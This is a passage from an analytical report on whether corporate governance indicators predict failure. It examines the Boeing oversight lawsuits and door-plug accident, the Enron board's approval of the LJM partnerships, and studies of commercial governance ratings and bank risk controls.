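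Zurn held that the shareholders had stated a claim on both grounds, the missing reporting system and the ignored alarm. She was taking their allegations as true, but the allegations had unusually good support. Before suing, the shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 documents through their legal right to inspect company records, and Zurn inferred that anything favourable to the board would have been among them. The evidence of what the minutes and charters left out is therefore strong, though there is weaker evidence of the reasons for the omissions.

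The evidence that the directors knew they were falling short is open to dispute. On 15 March 2019 Arthur Collins, an independent director, proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that every board meeting began with product safety at the medical-device maker Medtronic, where he had also been a director. Zurn treated his emails as direct proof that directors understood what they should have been doing. But Collins wrote them five days after the second crash and said he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem, so they may show only that he had just come to understand what the board should do.

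The parties settled in November 2021, and no court decided whether the directors had broken their duty. Boeing received $237.5 million under the settlement, which the court approved in 2022. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, describes the settlement as one of the largest ever in a suit of this kind.

### The new safety committee and the missing bolts

Boeing had begun to change its board before the settlement. In August 2019 the directors created an Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the safety of Boeing's products from design to maintenance. The next month they created a Product and Services Safety Organization, whose staff would investigate employees' safety concerns and complaints of undue pressure. Zurn's *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) sets out the settlement terms, which covered both bodies and required Boeing to have at least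 three directors with relevant expertise and to separate the posts of chairman and chief executive.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit opening the airline does not need. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The plug had no bolts holding it in place. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the aircraft's body to Renton with faulty rivets. To replace them, workers had to remove four bolts and open the plug, and nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing one. They replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. They did not record removing the bolts, and nobody did a quality inspection.

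The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. Its audit identified 97 alleged breaches of regulations, including quality-control failures at both Boeing and Spirit. The NTSB attributed the accident to production errors that reflected "systemic nonconformance issues", meaning work regularly departed from Boeing's own requirements. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement it signed in 2021. A federal judge rejected the resulting plea deal and remarked that it was unclear what Boeing had done to break the 2021 agreement.

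A second group of shareholders sued. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) presented the case as a chance for the court to widen directors' liability when a company reforms and then fails again. According to the two court records, the board that Zurn examined this time was very different.

| | Before and just after the 2018 crash (first suit) | Around the 2024 accident (second suit) |
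|---|---|---|
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, with at least 23 meetings between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | Not a regular item | Discussed at every meeting |
| Employees' safety concerns | Handled by middle managers, with no route to the board | Regular updates to the board on a confidential reporting programme |
| Response to the accident | First email to directors after a week, optional call after 25 days | Safety committee met within a day |
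| Ruling | Suit against the directors could proceed | Suit dismissed |

### The ruling of August 2026

On 13 August 2026 Zurn dismissed the second suit. Because these shareholders could not argue that the board had no reporting system, they argued that it had ignored the system's warnings. Their evidence was 95 pages of extracts from three years of reports to the directors, covering problems including inexperienced workers, faulty parts from Spirit, debris left inside aircraft, poor tool control and inadequate records.

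Zurn set these reports aside for different reasons. Some described business risks, such as a shortage of experienced workers, and Delaware judges leave decisions about those to directors. The shareholders could not connect others, including those on debris and unapproved parts, to the door plug. They also could not connect it with reports that employees doing certification work for the FAA had complained of interference, although delegated certification had been central to the first scandal.

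The shareholders' strongest evidence was a set of reports to the directors in 2022 and 2023 that mentioned FAA investigations and formal compliance actions. The FAA requires manufacturers to record the removal of parts, which workers at Renton had failed to do, and the shareholders argued that some of the investigations and actions concerned removal records. But they had not shown that the directors knew what the actions were about, so Zurn held that the directors could not have consciously ignored the problem.

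The other kind concerned "stamping", in which a worker certifies that a task is finished. Boeing's compliance reports listed incorrect stamping as part of a high-priority risk. During 2022 managers analysed the causes, introduced compulsory training and simplified the instructions. But according to the 2023 report, the rate of incorrect stamping had stayed "steady" since 2021 and the work had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn concluded that the reports were not a warning that the board itself had to act, because managers were working on the problem.

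She also rejected the claim that the board had knowingly set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. In December 2022 managers gave a presentation that listed staffing, quality, the supply chain and the state of the factory as risks to the schedule, and delayed the target of 38 aircraft a month by about half a year. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* credits the board with agreeing to slow production for safety. The ruling supports a weaker claim, that management delayed its targets when it could not keep to the schedule or when a defect or a regulator forced it to.

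### Why good faith did not mean the reforms had worked

The new bodies helped the directors because, under the law, directors meet their basic duty by making a real effort to set up a reasonable reporting system and then attending to it, even if the system performs badly. A committee that met 23 times and read regular reports on defects is good evidence of effort. The shareholders' own complaint added to that evidence because they had drawn it from those reports. Zurn quoted with approval a line from the defendants' brief, "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and wrote that the shareholders' theory risked turning the depth of Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

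The same documents can support the directors' legal defense and still raise doubts about whether the reforms made Boeing's aircraft safer. The stamping report helped the directors in court because it described training, analysis and plans, but an engineer would care more that two years of effort had not changed the rate. Similarly, if the directors did not know what the reported FAA actions were about, they could not have ignored them in bad faith, but the reporting system would then have failed to tell them that Boeing might be breaking the rules on removing parts.

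One accident cannot show that the safety committee was useless, and nobody knows how many defects Boeing would have let through without it. Boeing had also lost many experienced workers because of the pandemic. The committee responded far faster than the board had in 2018, and some of its members visited the Renton factory within two weeks. But the FAA's audit and the NTSB's findings both indicate that, four years after the committee began work, Boeing's problems went well beyond one crew and one set of bolts.

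The evidence in court was also narrow. According to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025), Zurn had ruled that the shareholders must base their complaint on the company records they had obtained and could not gather further evidence first. Boeing's managers had written most of those records for the directors, so the records are much better evidence of what the board heard than of what happened on the factory floor.

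Law firms have been the main commentators on the ruling, and their clients tend to be boards. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, who wrote *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, are partners at Sullivan & Cromwell, which represented Boeing and the directors in the case, as their article states. They stress that reports of risks under investigation may show a system is working, the argument that won the case for their clients. A Wachtell Lipton memorandum, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), calls the ruling "a welcome reminder" that an appropriately documented good-faith effort protects directors.

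Yim, Cohen and Weiden are more cautious in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. They note that reports of legal violations had continued for several years, and they read the ruling as narrower than other recent ones. They contrast it with a 2025 case in which the same court let a suit against the directors of Regions Bank proceed because the board had spent a year and a half working out how to end an unlawful practice. On their account, the cases differ because the bank's directors chose to delay so that they could replace the income they would lose, while Boeing's records showed no such choice.

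The ruling also gives boards a reason to keep good records whether or not safety improves. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises companies to write down the cause of each risk, who is responsible for it and what they did in response, because doing so helped Boeing. This is sound advice for running a safety programme, but it is also close to the incentive Krawiec described for compliance programmes. Nothing in the record suggests Boeing's committee existed for show, but a company whose committee did would benefit from many of the same documents.

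### Could anyone have read it in the charters?

A sceptic could argue that Boeing does not belong beside BP because its governance indicators were never strong. Before 2018, its board's committee charters did not mention aircraft safety. The shareholders' complaint named six US airlines, including Southwest, Delta and United, whose boards had safety committees or similar controls. On this view, Boeing's governance was visibly weak on safety, and people missed this because they looked at the directors' careers instead of their duties.

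Much of this is right, and it makes Boeing a less clear case than BP, where outsiders had no comparable document to read. But before the crashes there was little reason to treat a charter that did not mention safety as a warning. The complaint's examples were airlines, which do not design aircraft, so they do not show that manufacturers usually had a safety committee. Delaware's highest court did not fault a board for lacking a product-safety committee until *Marchand*, in June 2019. After the 2021 ruling, Holland & Knight advised boards to review their charters, which would have been unnecessary if most charters already covered such risks.

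The sceptic's test also gives the wrong answer for 2023. By then Boeing had the committee, the expert directors and the regular reports, and someone reading its charters would have had no reason to worry about the Renton factory. This is still an imperfect example of a misleading indicator, because the committee's remit included manufacturing and so covered the accident. It is also unclear who relied on the reforms. Investors are suing Boeing in a federal court in Virginia over its public statements about safety. The case was still pending in August 2026, although an appeals court had just overturned the order that let them sue as a class.

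The flat stamping rate would have been more useful to an outsider than anything in the charters. It appeared in the 2023 compliance report to the audit committee, a report the shareholders obtained only by demanding Boeing's records after the door plug blew out.

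## Why did Enron's ethics code and admired board fail to protect it?

Enron already had directors with relevant expertise, as the Boeing settlement required of Boeing. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and several of his colleagues had long careers in finance. Yet Enron went bankrupt because of its accounting, the subject these directors knew best.

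### What Enron could show in 2000

In July 2000 Enron gave every employee its code of ethics, with a memo from Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, asking them to act lawfully and honestly. The board had five committees (executive, finance, audit, compensation and nominating) and written governance guidelines. The guidelines and most of the committees' charters are among the exhibits from a May 2002 hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Besides Jaedicke, the audit committee included Wendy Gramm, who had chaired the federal agency that regulates futures trading, and John Wakeham, a chartered accountant and former British energy secretary.

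Outsiders admired the company and its board too. In a December press release, Enron (2000) said *Fortune* magazine had named it America's most innovative company for five years running and ranked it first for quality of management. Johnson (2002), writing in *The Washington Post* three months after the bankruptcy, reported that the business magazine *Chief Executive* had placed Enron's board among the nation's five best, under the headline "Enron, A Board That Runs Deep", and had praised the directors' credentials and attendance. Horton, in *Leggo my ego*, a column for company directors, cites the top-five ranking as an example of why such rankings are "ludicrous".

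In the 2001 edition of Chief Executive's ranking, *America's Best & Worst Boards*, the judges wrote that they could not go into the boardroom and that a company's published documents made it hard to tell how independent its board was. They therefore looked harder at structure, such as written principles and a formal process for evaluating the chief executive. They also noted that most good-sized companies now met their criteria for who should sit on a board, so those criteria no longer did much to separate good boards from bad ones. General Motors was named one of that year's five best boards for its investor website.

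### A fund run by the chief financial officer

Enron's trading business needed large lines of credit, which required a good credit rating. To keep that rating, the company wanted to report low debt and steady earnings, but its power plants and other projects tied up money for years before they paid off. Enron had trouble finding buyers for them. One solution was to sell them to partnerships that were closely tied to Enron but did not appear in its accounts. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) describe the accounting rule in *Report of Investigation*, the inquiry that Enron's board commissioned. A company could treat such an entity as separate if an independent owner controlled it and put in money equal to at least 3 percent of its assets, and if that money stayed at risk throughout.

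In 1999 Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, proposed to run partnerships of this kind himself, under the name LJM. Banks, pension funds and other investors would supply most of the money, and Fastow would manage the funds and share in the profits. LJM would trade mainly with Enron. If it bought an Enron asset for $10 million less than the asset was worth, Enron's shareholders would lose $10 million and Fastow would receive part of it. He also knew Enron's assets and profit margins better than almost anyone who might bargain against him.

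Enron's code barred employees from profiting from a business that dealt with the company. But it allowed an exception if the employee disclosed the interest in writing to the chairman and chief executive and he decided it would not harm Enron. Lay approved Fastow's request and asked the board to ratify his decision, although the code did not require board approval.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, probably came up with the idea of asking the board to approve LJM. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, one of the firm's accounting specialists, emailed a colleague to ask why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve the plan. David Duncan, who led Andersen's team at Enron, agreed that it was a bad idea and replied that the firm would insist on board approval. Andersen treated the directors' consent as a safeguard, and the directors later cited Andersen's support to defend themselves.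 Neuhausen raised his objection a month before the board voted, so criticism of LJM is not only hindsight.

The directors approved the arrangement three times, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations:

- On 28 June 1999 they approved the first fund in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a share split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. They had received the papers by fax three days earlier, and the finance committee had not reviewed the proposal as it usually would.
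- In October 1999 the finance committee discussed a second, larger fund in a 90-minute meeting, and the full board approved it the next day. The bank Merrill Lynch released the document offering the fund to investors a day later, so Fastow had evidently not expected a refusal.
- In October 2000 they approved a third fund, which never became active, with even less debate.

No director recalled reviewing the fund's offering document, and one had received it in the post and thrown it away unread. The document named two more of Enron's finance staff as principals, although neither had permission under the ethics code, and advertised their inside knowledge of Enron.

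Jaedicke and Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, later argued that the board had "applied" the code and had not waived it. All three proposals asked the directors to approve a waiver, so the distinction means little. The two men did have a point about the text, though, because the code explained how to get an exception approved and so did not ban conflicts of interest outright.

### What became of the controls

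Most of the directors said the conflict had not troubled them because Enron had controls to keep the deals fair. The Senate investigators and the board's own inquiry compared these controls with what managers and directors did.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer approves every deal with LJM (from October 1999) | He signed, but did not judge whether the deals were fair to Enron. Staff closed some deals before they had finished the paperwork |
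| Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, also approves every deal (from October 2000) | Skilling testified that he was unaware of any such duty |
| The audit committee reviews the deals every year | It held two reviews of 15 to 30 minutes each, using a list with a few words on each deal |
| The finance committee reviews the deals every quarter (from October 2000) | It held one review, in February 2001, using the same list |
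| The compensation committee checks once what Fastow earns from LJM (October 2000) | Its chairman twice asked a member of staff for senior officers' outside income, without naming Fastow, and then let the matter drop |

No member of the audit committee ever asked for the approval forms that would have shown the terms of each deal, though they were usually only a few pages long. In at least 13 deals between Enron and LJM, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow, who sometimes pressed them to get better terms for LJM.

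In May 2000 managers told the finance committee to expect a return of about 18 percent from the second fund. That October LJM reported a 69 percent return to its investors. The directors did not learn how much Fastow had made until October 2001, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more than $7 million. Two of them telephoned him, and he put the figure at $45 million. One of them, Charles LeMaistre, wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. The board put Fastow on leave the day after the call.

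LJM also enabled Enron to hide losses. In 2000 the company set up four structures called Raptors, which were supposed to cover any fall in the value of certain Enron investments. A real hedge passes the loss to somebody else. LJM put $30 million into each Raptor and took out about $40 million within six months, leaving little except claims on Enron's own shares. Enron was insuring itself, and the insurance grew weaker as its share price fell. Powers and colleagues found that deals of this kind had inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

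When Enron ended the Raptors in October 2001, it took a pre-tax charge of about $710 million and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Investors sold their shares, the rating agencies downgraded Enron's debt, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

### Behind the list of committees

The Senate subcommittee interviewed 13 past and present directors about how the board worked. They described relations as harmonious and could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone voted against a proposal. The board normally met five times a year. Full board and committee meetings each lasted one to two hours, and most directors sat on three committees. Johnson reported that minutes from 1999 and 2000 indicate the audit committee rarely spent more than 75 minutes with Enron's executives.

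Directors had regular contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not routinely meet without management. The audit committee did offer Andersen's staff the chance to speak privately. But Jaedicke was the only member who contacted the auditors about Enron between meetings, and he did so rarely.

A unanimous vote is weak evidence on its own, because a board may settle its disagreements beforehand. But there is little sign that Enron's directors disagreed at any stage. They said they had asked probing questions, but the subcommittee's staff reviewed more than 350 boxes of documents and could not substantiate this.

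Many directors also had financial ties to the company. Enron paid John Urquhart $493,914 for consulting in 2000, on top of his fees as a director, and paid Wakeham $72,000. Winokur sat on the board of a firm that sold equipment to Enron's subsidiaries. Enron and Lay had given nearly $600,000 in five years to a Texas cancer centre whose former and current presidents were both Enron directors. Each director's pay for 2000, mostly in shares and options, was worth about $350,000, more than twice the national average.

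The directors' lawyer called these ties "insignificant", and the business magazine strategy+business later claimed that Enron's board had met "even the most rigorous independence criteria". But Urquhart would have failed any test that excludes directors with large business ties to the company. The board was less independent than its reputation suggested, and outsiders could have seen part of the evidence, because Enron disclosed Urquhart's consulting fees in the statement it sent to shareholders before their annual meeting.

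Financial ties explain only some of the board's passivity. Jaedicke does not appear on the subcommittee's list of directors with such ties, yet his committee spent less than half an hour a year on LJM. Sonnenfeld's *What Makes Great Boards Great* (2002) found no broad pattern of incompetence or corruption on the boards of Enron and other companies that failed in those years.

### The warnings

The first warning on the subcommittee's list dates from 7 February 1999, when Andersen briefed the audit committee in London. The auditors handed out a page that named four areas of Enron's accounting and rated each high risk on at least one count. In his notes for the meeting, David Duncan wrote that many of the practices "push limits" and that others could take a different view of them. In 2002, a lawyer for another Andersen partner at the meeting confirmed that Duncan had told the committee this.

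Jaedicke did not recall the phrase. He remembered hearing that the transactions were complex, and that the auditors usually said they were comfortable with them when the committee asked. By 2002 Andersen was under criminal indictment over its Enron work, so its partners had good reason to show that they had spoken up. The committee certainly received the page of ratings, but it is less certain that the auditors used the phrase. Andersen recommended no change at that meeting, and no director asked for a second opinion. The auditors gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

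Later warnings came as figures. In May 2000 the finance committee heard that LJM's second fund had produced $2 billion in cash flow for Enron in six months, and that Fastow spent three hours a week on LJM. Nobody asked how so little work could bring in so much money. That October the committee saw a chart showing that $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets was held in affiliates outside its accounts. In April 2001 directors learned that 64 percent of the company's investments were "troubled" or performing below expectations. Skilling, by then chief executive, resigned unexpectedly in August.

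The day after Jeffrey Skilling resigned, Enron employee Sherron Watkins wrote to Kenneth Lay that she feared the company would "implode" in accounting scandals, and she named the special-purpose entities called the Raptors. The outside directors heard only in October that an anonymous employee had raised concerns. Enron's law firm told them that a preliminary inquiry had found nothing worth pursuing. The directors did not ask who had written the letter, and most left the meeting thinking the company was on track.

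Outsiders had much less information. Enron's annual filings for 1999 and 2000 described its dealings with LJM and other affiliates in a footnote of about a page, and the subcommittee found the 2000 version nearly unintelligible. In March 2001 a *Fortune* article questioned the opacity of the accounts. After the scandal broke, Enron described the same dealings clearly in nine pages, so it could have explained them clearly earlier despite their complexity.

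### Were the directors deceived?

All 13 directors rejected the finding of the board's own inquiry that they had failed in their duty. Winokur and John Duncan, the former chairman of the executive committee, told senators that others had hidden the problems from the board. Winokur added that a director's job is part-time. He had been one of the three members of the inquiry whose conclusion he now disputed.

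Managers and advisers kept a good deal from the board. Andersen's internal reviews put Enron in the firm's highest risk category, and in February 2001 fourteen of its partners met to decide whether to keep the company as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest at length and kept the account, which had earned the firm about $52 million the year before. The directors said they knew nothing of these doubts or of the repairs to the failing Raptors, and most learned of the $1.2 billion cut in equity from a newspaper. The subcommittee accepted that managers had sometimes misled them.

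It replied that the directors had known enough to act. They knew from the proposals that the chief financial officer would be bargaining with his own company. The auditors had told them that the accounting was high-risk. The fourth Raptor, which they said nobody had told them about, was on a list that two of their committees reviewed.

The reply is convincing on LJM. None of the directors or the three expert witnesses at the hearing could recall a similar arrangement at another public company. Robert Campbell, a former head of the oil company Sunoco, said he would have voted against the plan and resigned the next day if the board had adopted it.

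The directors have a better defense on the accounting. Andersen gave Enron a clean audit opinion every year, and directors of most companies would accept that. But Andersen had helped design the structures it was auditing. When Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether an auditor had ever told him that it was too close to management, he said no, and that such auditors "would not last very long".

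The board's inquiry could not compel anyone to testify and had access to only some of Andersen's papers, and Fastow refused to answer most or all of its questions. The Senate subcommittee, which could subpoena documents, reached much the same view of the board.

### What the exceptions revealed

According to the minutes of the three board meetings that approved LJM, Enron's chief financial officer asked for permission to have the same conflict of interest three times in 16 months, and the directors agreed each time. The controls increased with each request, from none in the first to a long list in the third, which suggests that people at Enron could see the risk growing.

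An outsider can therefore learn more from a company's exceptions to a rule than from the rule itself. A rule is easy to write and reflects what the company wants people to believe about it, while an exception shows what the company decided when the rule got in the way of something it wanted. It is also easy to check whether the conditions attached to an exception were met. Enron's finance committee was supposed to review LJM every quarter, and anyone who had asked to see those reviews would have found only one.

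Even if Enron had granted no exceptions to its ethics code, its staff could still have been breaking it. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that anyone except Fastow had permission to own a share of the partnerships, yet Michael Kopper, who worked for him, made at least $10 million from them and several others made smaller sums. These employees do not appear in the record of exceptions because they never asked for one. A long list of exceptions is not necessarily bad either, since a careful company may write strict rules and grant sensible exceptions. It matters more who asks, whether anyone is refused, and whether somebody checks the conditions afterwards. Companies seldom publish this information, so an outsider would usually have to ask for it.

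### From fraud to physical safety

Enron's failure was a financial fraud, and parts of it have no counterpart in a refinery or an aircraft factory. Fastow profited from defeating the controls, whereas the Texas City supervisors who put off repairing a gauge gained nothing from an explosion. Controls that guard against a dishonest insider, such as checks on an officer's outside income, would have done little to protect the refinery. Enron's hidden losses brought the company down once investors learned of them, but a faulty gauge can cause an explosion without anyone knowing it is faulty.

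Failures like Enron's do overlap with safety failures. Asmus and Piasecki, discussing Enron's implications for environmental, health and safety management, noted that companies are often under pressure to keep liabilities in those areas off the balance sheet too, and recommended truly independent outside audits. Deception also plays a part in some safety failures, as the criminal charge against Boeing over pilot training shows.

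Enron is most useful as a test of a common remedy, putting experts on the board. Its audit committee had the right expertise for the risk that destroyed the company, yet in a year its members spent less time on LJM than it would take to read the approval forms carefully. An engineer on an oil company's board could make the same mistake. One board's failure cannot show that expertise does no good, but it does show that expertise does not ensure directors will examine the risks they understand.

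Of the lessons from Enron, the one about exceptions applies best to safety failures. When supervisors at Texas City started the unit with a level gauge they knew needed repair, they in effect granted an exception that an outsider could not have learned about from the written startup procedure. A list of the equipment that managers had agreed to run unrepaired, with the promised repair date for each item, would have been a better guide to the refinery's safety than its procedures or its injury rate.

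## Do governance ratings and ethics codes predict failure across many firms?

BP, Boeing and Enron are famous because they failed, so we cannot tell from them how well an indicator separates companies that fail from those that do not. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 companies fail, and that 95 percent of the companies that fail have an ethics code, as do 94 percent of the rest.

| | Fail | Do not fail | Chance of failure |
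|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics code | 95 | 9,306 | 1.01 percent |
| No ethics code | 5 | 594 | 0.83 percent |

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 companies fail, and that about 95 percent of both the failures and the survivors have an ethics code. Learning that a company had a code would leave its estimated chance of failure at about 1 percent. A researcher who studied only the failures might conclude that codes are useless, while one who studied only the survivors might conclude that they work, and neither could learn much without comparing the two groups.

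Enron had an ethics code, but so did nearly all large American companies, so having one did little to distinguish it from companies that didn't fail. A code would be informative if failing companies lacked one much more often than others did. In an invented example where only half of failing companies had a code, a company without one would have a nearly 8 percent chance of failure, compared with about 0.5 percent for a company with one.

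### Admired boards and failed boards

Some standard signs of a good board are as common as ethics codes. Sonnenfeld's 2002 article on boards cited a survey of 5,000 public companies in which 99 percent of boards had an audit committee and 91 percent had a compensation committee. To examine signs that vary more, he compared the companies that *Fortune* placed among the most and least admired in the United States in its 2001 rankings.

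Directors of the most and least admired companies attended meetings equally well. Several directors of General Electric, the most admired company, owned less than $100,000 of its shares, while all the directors of the least admired companies owned substantial stakes. Kmart, LTV Steel and US Airways, among the least admired, had only one or two insiders on their boards, while Home Depot once had five on a board of 11 and about half of Microsoft's directors were insiders.

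This comparison improves on case studies of failure because it includes successful companies. But Sonnenfeld gave examples rather than statistics, and he used reputation as the outcome. *Fortune* had admired Enron too, so its rankings are partly another indicator of the kind he was testing.

Several firms were by then selling ratings that condensed dozens of such signs into one score. Sonnenfeld criticised the two best known, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and GovernanceMetrics International (GMI), in *Good governance and the misleading myths of bad metrics*. In early 2003, a few months before a massive scandal at the health-care company HealthSouth, ISS rated the company's governance above that of 92 percent of its industry peers. ISS had praised its large majority of outside directors and their attendance. At about the same time, GMI rated Boeing "Above Average" shortly before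 a crisis that led to a change of leadership, and gave below-average ratings to Dell, Southwest Airlines and UPS. ISS also sold governance advice to some of the companies it rated.

Sonnenfeld chose these examples, which make the raters look bad, knowing how the companies had turned out. The raters were just as selective in their advertising. ISS publicised the low score it had given Adelphia before that company's governance scandal, and its rival The Corporate Library claimed to have identified Enron's board as a likely source of trouble before the collapse. A rater that scored thousands of companies at random would still get some strikingly right and others badly wrong. A fair test has to compare all the ratings with what happened afterwards.

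### Four ratings and five outcomes

Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008), in *Rating the Ratings*, ran such a test on four commercial raters. They examined more than 15,000 ratings of 6,827 companies from late 2005 to early 2007, according to Stanford GSB's *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings* (2009). Investors took these ratings seriously. ISS's clients included 24 of the top 25 mutual funds, and the company sold for about $40 million and then, five years later, for about $550 million.

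The main analysis compared each company's rating at the end of 2005 with five outcomes. The two rare, bad outcomes were a restatement (a correction to accounts the company has already published) and a class-action lawsuit. The other three were return on assets, market value relative to the book value of assets, and share returns beyond what the usual risk factors explain.

| Rater | US companies rated | Basis of the rating | What higher ratings went with |
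|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity | 6,714 | Statistical screening, mainly of accounts | Fewer restatements and lawsuits, higher profits and share returns |
| ISS | 5,059 | 64 weighted features, mostly of governance | Almost nothing |
| The Corporate Library | 1,906 | Analysts' judgement, graded A to F | Higher profits and share returns in some tests |
| GMI | 1,565 | Several hundred yes-or-no items | Fewer restatements, and fewer lawsuits in some tests |

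The four raters' scores showed little agreement overall, which suggests they were not measuring the same quality. The correlation between the ISS and GMI ratings was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the other five pairs it was between about −0.01 and 0.08, so one rater's score for a company was almost no help in predicting the other's.

GMI's rating was the best of the four at predicting restatements, so Daines and colleagues tested how much it helped in practice. Of 1,489 companies, 108 restated their accounts. A statistical model using only ordinary financial data, such as a company's size and debt, flagged 98 companies as likely to restate, and 11 of them did. With GMI's rating added, the model flagged 240 companies, of which 28 restated.

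The rating therefore more than doubled the number of correct warnings, but the share of warnings that were correct rose only from 11 to 12 percent. About 7 percent of all the companies restated, so a random selection of 240 would include about 17 restatements on average. The model with the rating found 28 among the 240 companies it flagged and missed 80 others. These figures probably overstate how well the rating predicts restatements, because the researchers tested the model on the same companies they had used to build it. They acknowledged that an investor who greatly feared owning one bad company might accept many false alarms.

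Audit Integrity had the best overall record. A one-standard-deviation improvement in its rating was associated with a return on assets 2.6 percentage points higher. The worst-rated tenth of companies earned share returns about 0.86 percent a month below what their risk would predict.

But Audit Integrity mostly examined accounts. More than 90 features of companies' governance together explained only 5 percent of the variation in its ratings, compared with 49 percent for ISS. The ISS rating, which reflected these features most closely, had almost no predictive power. GMI is a partial exception, because governance features explained 41 percent of the variation in its ratings and it still had some success in predicting restatements.

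Daines and colleagues pointed out that restatements are also an awkward measure of bad governance, because somebody has to detect an error before the company can correct it. A company with weak oversight may never restate anything. None of the five outcomes was a physical accident, so the study is direct evidence about failures like Enron's but only indirect evidence about accidents at refineries or on aircraft.

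The version in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010), concluded that the ratings did not give shareholders useful information. It is less clear why investors paid for them. One possibility the researchers raised is that investors wanted the underlying data, which are expensive to collect. Another is that a fund could point to the ratings if clients accused it of investing carelessly, which is close to the protection that Meyer and Rowan thought organisations gain from formal structures. ISS itself seems to have relied little on its ratings, since the voting advice it gave shareholders was only weakly related to them.

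### What a fall in the share price can show

So many things affect a company's profits and lawsuits that a real effect of governance could be hard to detect. Guest and Nerino (2019), in *Do Corporate Governance Ratings Change Investor Expectations*, tried to avoid this problem by looking at share prices in the three days around a change of rating. They used 18,911 changes to ISS ratings between 2005 and 2016, after excluding any that came close to other news, such as a merger or an earnings report.

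Neither the upgrades nor the 13,432 downgrades as a whole had a significant effect on share prices, but most of the downgrades were tiny. For downgrades of at least one point on a ten-point scale, shares fell by an average of 0.26 percent relative to the market. For the 340 downgrades of more than two points, they fell by an average of 1.14 percent.

Daines and colleagues had run a similar test and found no meaningful effect. Guest and Nerino reproduced that result and showed that it came from fitting a single line through upgrades and downgrades. Upgrades did not move prices, so including them hid the effect of downgrades. Prices also fell after downgrades of companies whose governance had not changed in the previous year, which suggests that investors were responding to the rater's judgement and not just to old news about the board.

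This is good evidence that investors paid attention to large downgrades, but it doesn't show that the ratings predict disasters. A company worth $10 billion would lose 1.14 percent of its value, or $114 million, if investors expected its managers to waste that much money, but also if they thought its chance of becoming worthless had risen by 1.14 percentage points.

Guest and Nerino's other results suggest that investors were worried about waste. Prices fell further at companies with plenty of spare cash and few good ways to invest it, where careless managers can do the most damage. They also tested whether investors were reacting to a greater risk of very bad outcomes. Prices fell further at companies with volatile shares, as this explanation would predict, but not at companies with heavy debts, and they concluded that the evidence did not support the explanation.

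A share price also reflects only what investors believe at the time, and they can be badly wrong about rare losses. Among large banks, the shares that did best in 2006 lost the most in the financial crisis that followed.

### Boards and risk officers in the 2008 crisis

In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) compared the share returns of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards in 2006 generally did worse than the rest, although conventional measures counted them as better governed.

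Beltratti and Stulz offered two explanations. The conventional view of good governance might be wrong, or these banks might have taken risks that the market rewarded until the crisis. They thought the pattern of returns in 2006 supported the second. In slides on the research, Stulz (2012) added that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were already closer to default in 2006, and that theory gives no reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk. A board can serve shareholders faithfully and still make the bank more dangerous to everyone else, because shareholders keep the gains when a gamble pays off, while depositors, lenders and taxpayers may bear much of the loss when it does not.

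In the same study, banks with more Tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first) did better in the crisis, as did those that relied more on deposits and less on short-term borrowing in the money markets. These figures measure how easily a bank can fail, and they predicted performance for the same banks and months for which the board measure gave the wrong prediction.

The researchers found no systematic evidence that stronger regulation helped. They cautioned that they had measured regulators' formal powers, and that an active regulator might affect a bank very differently from a passive one with the same powers.

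A governance indicator can also be aimed at a specific danger. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large listed American banking groups, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From the banks' public filings, and sometimes by asking the banks themselves, they collected six facts for each year:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer responsible for risk across the whole group
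- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for other banks

They combined the six facts into one index, with weights based on how the facts varied together. They measured risk mainly by the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which was 4.7 percent for the typical bank.

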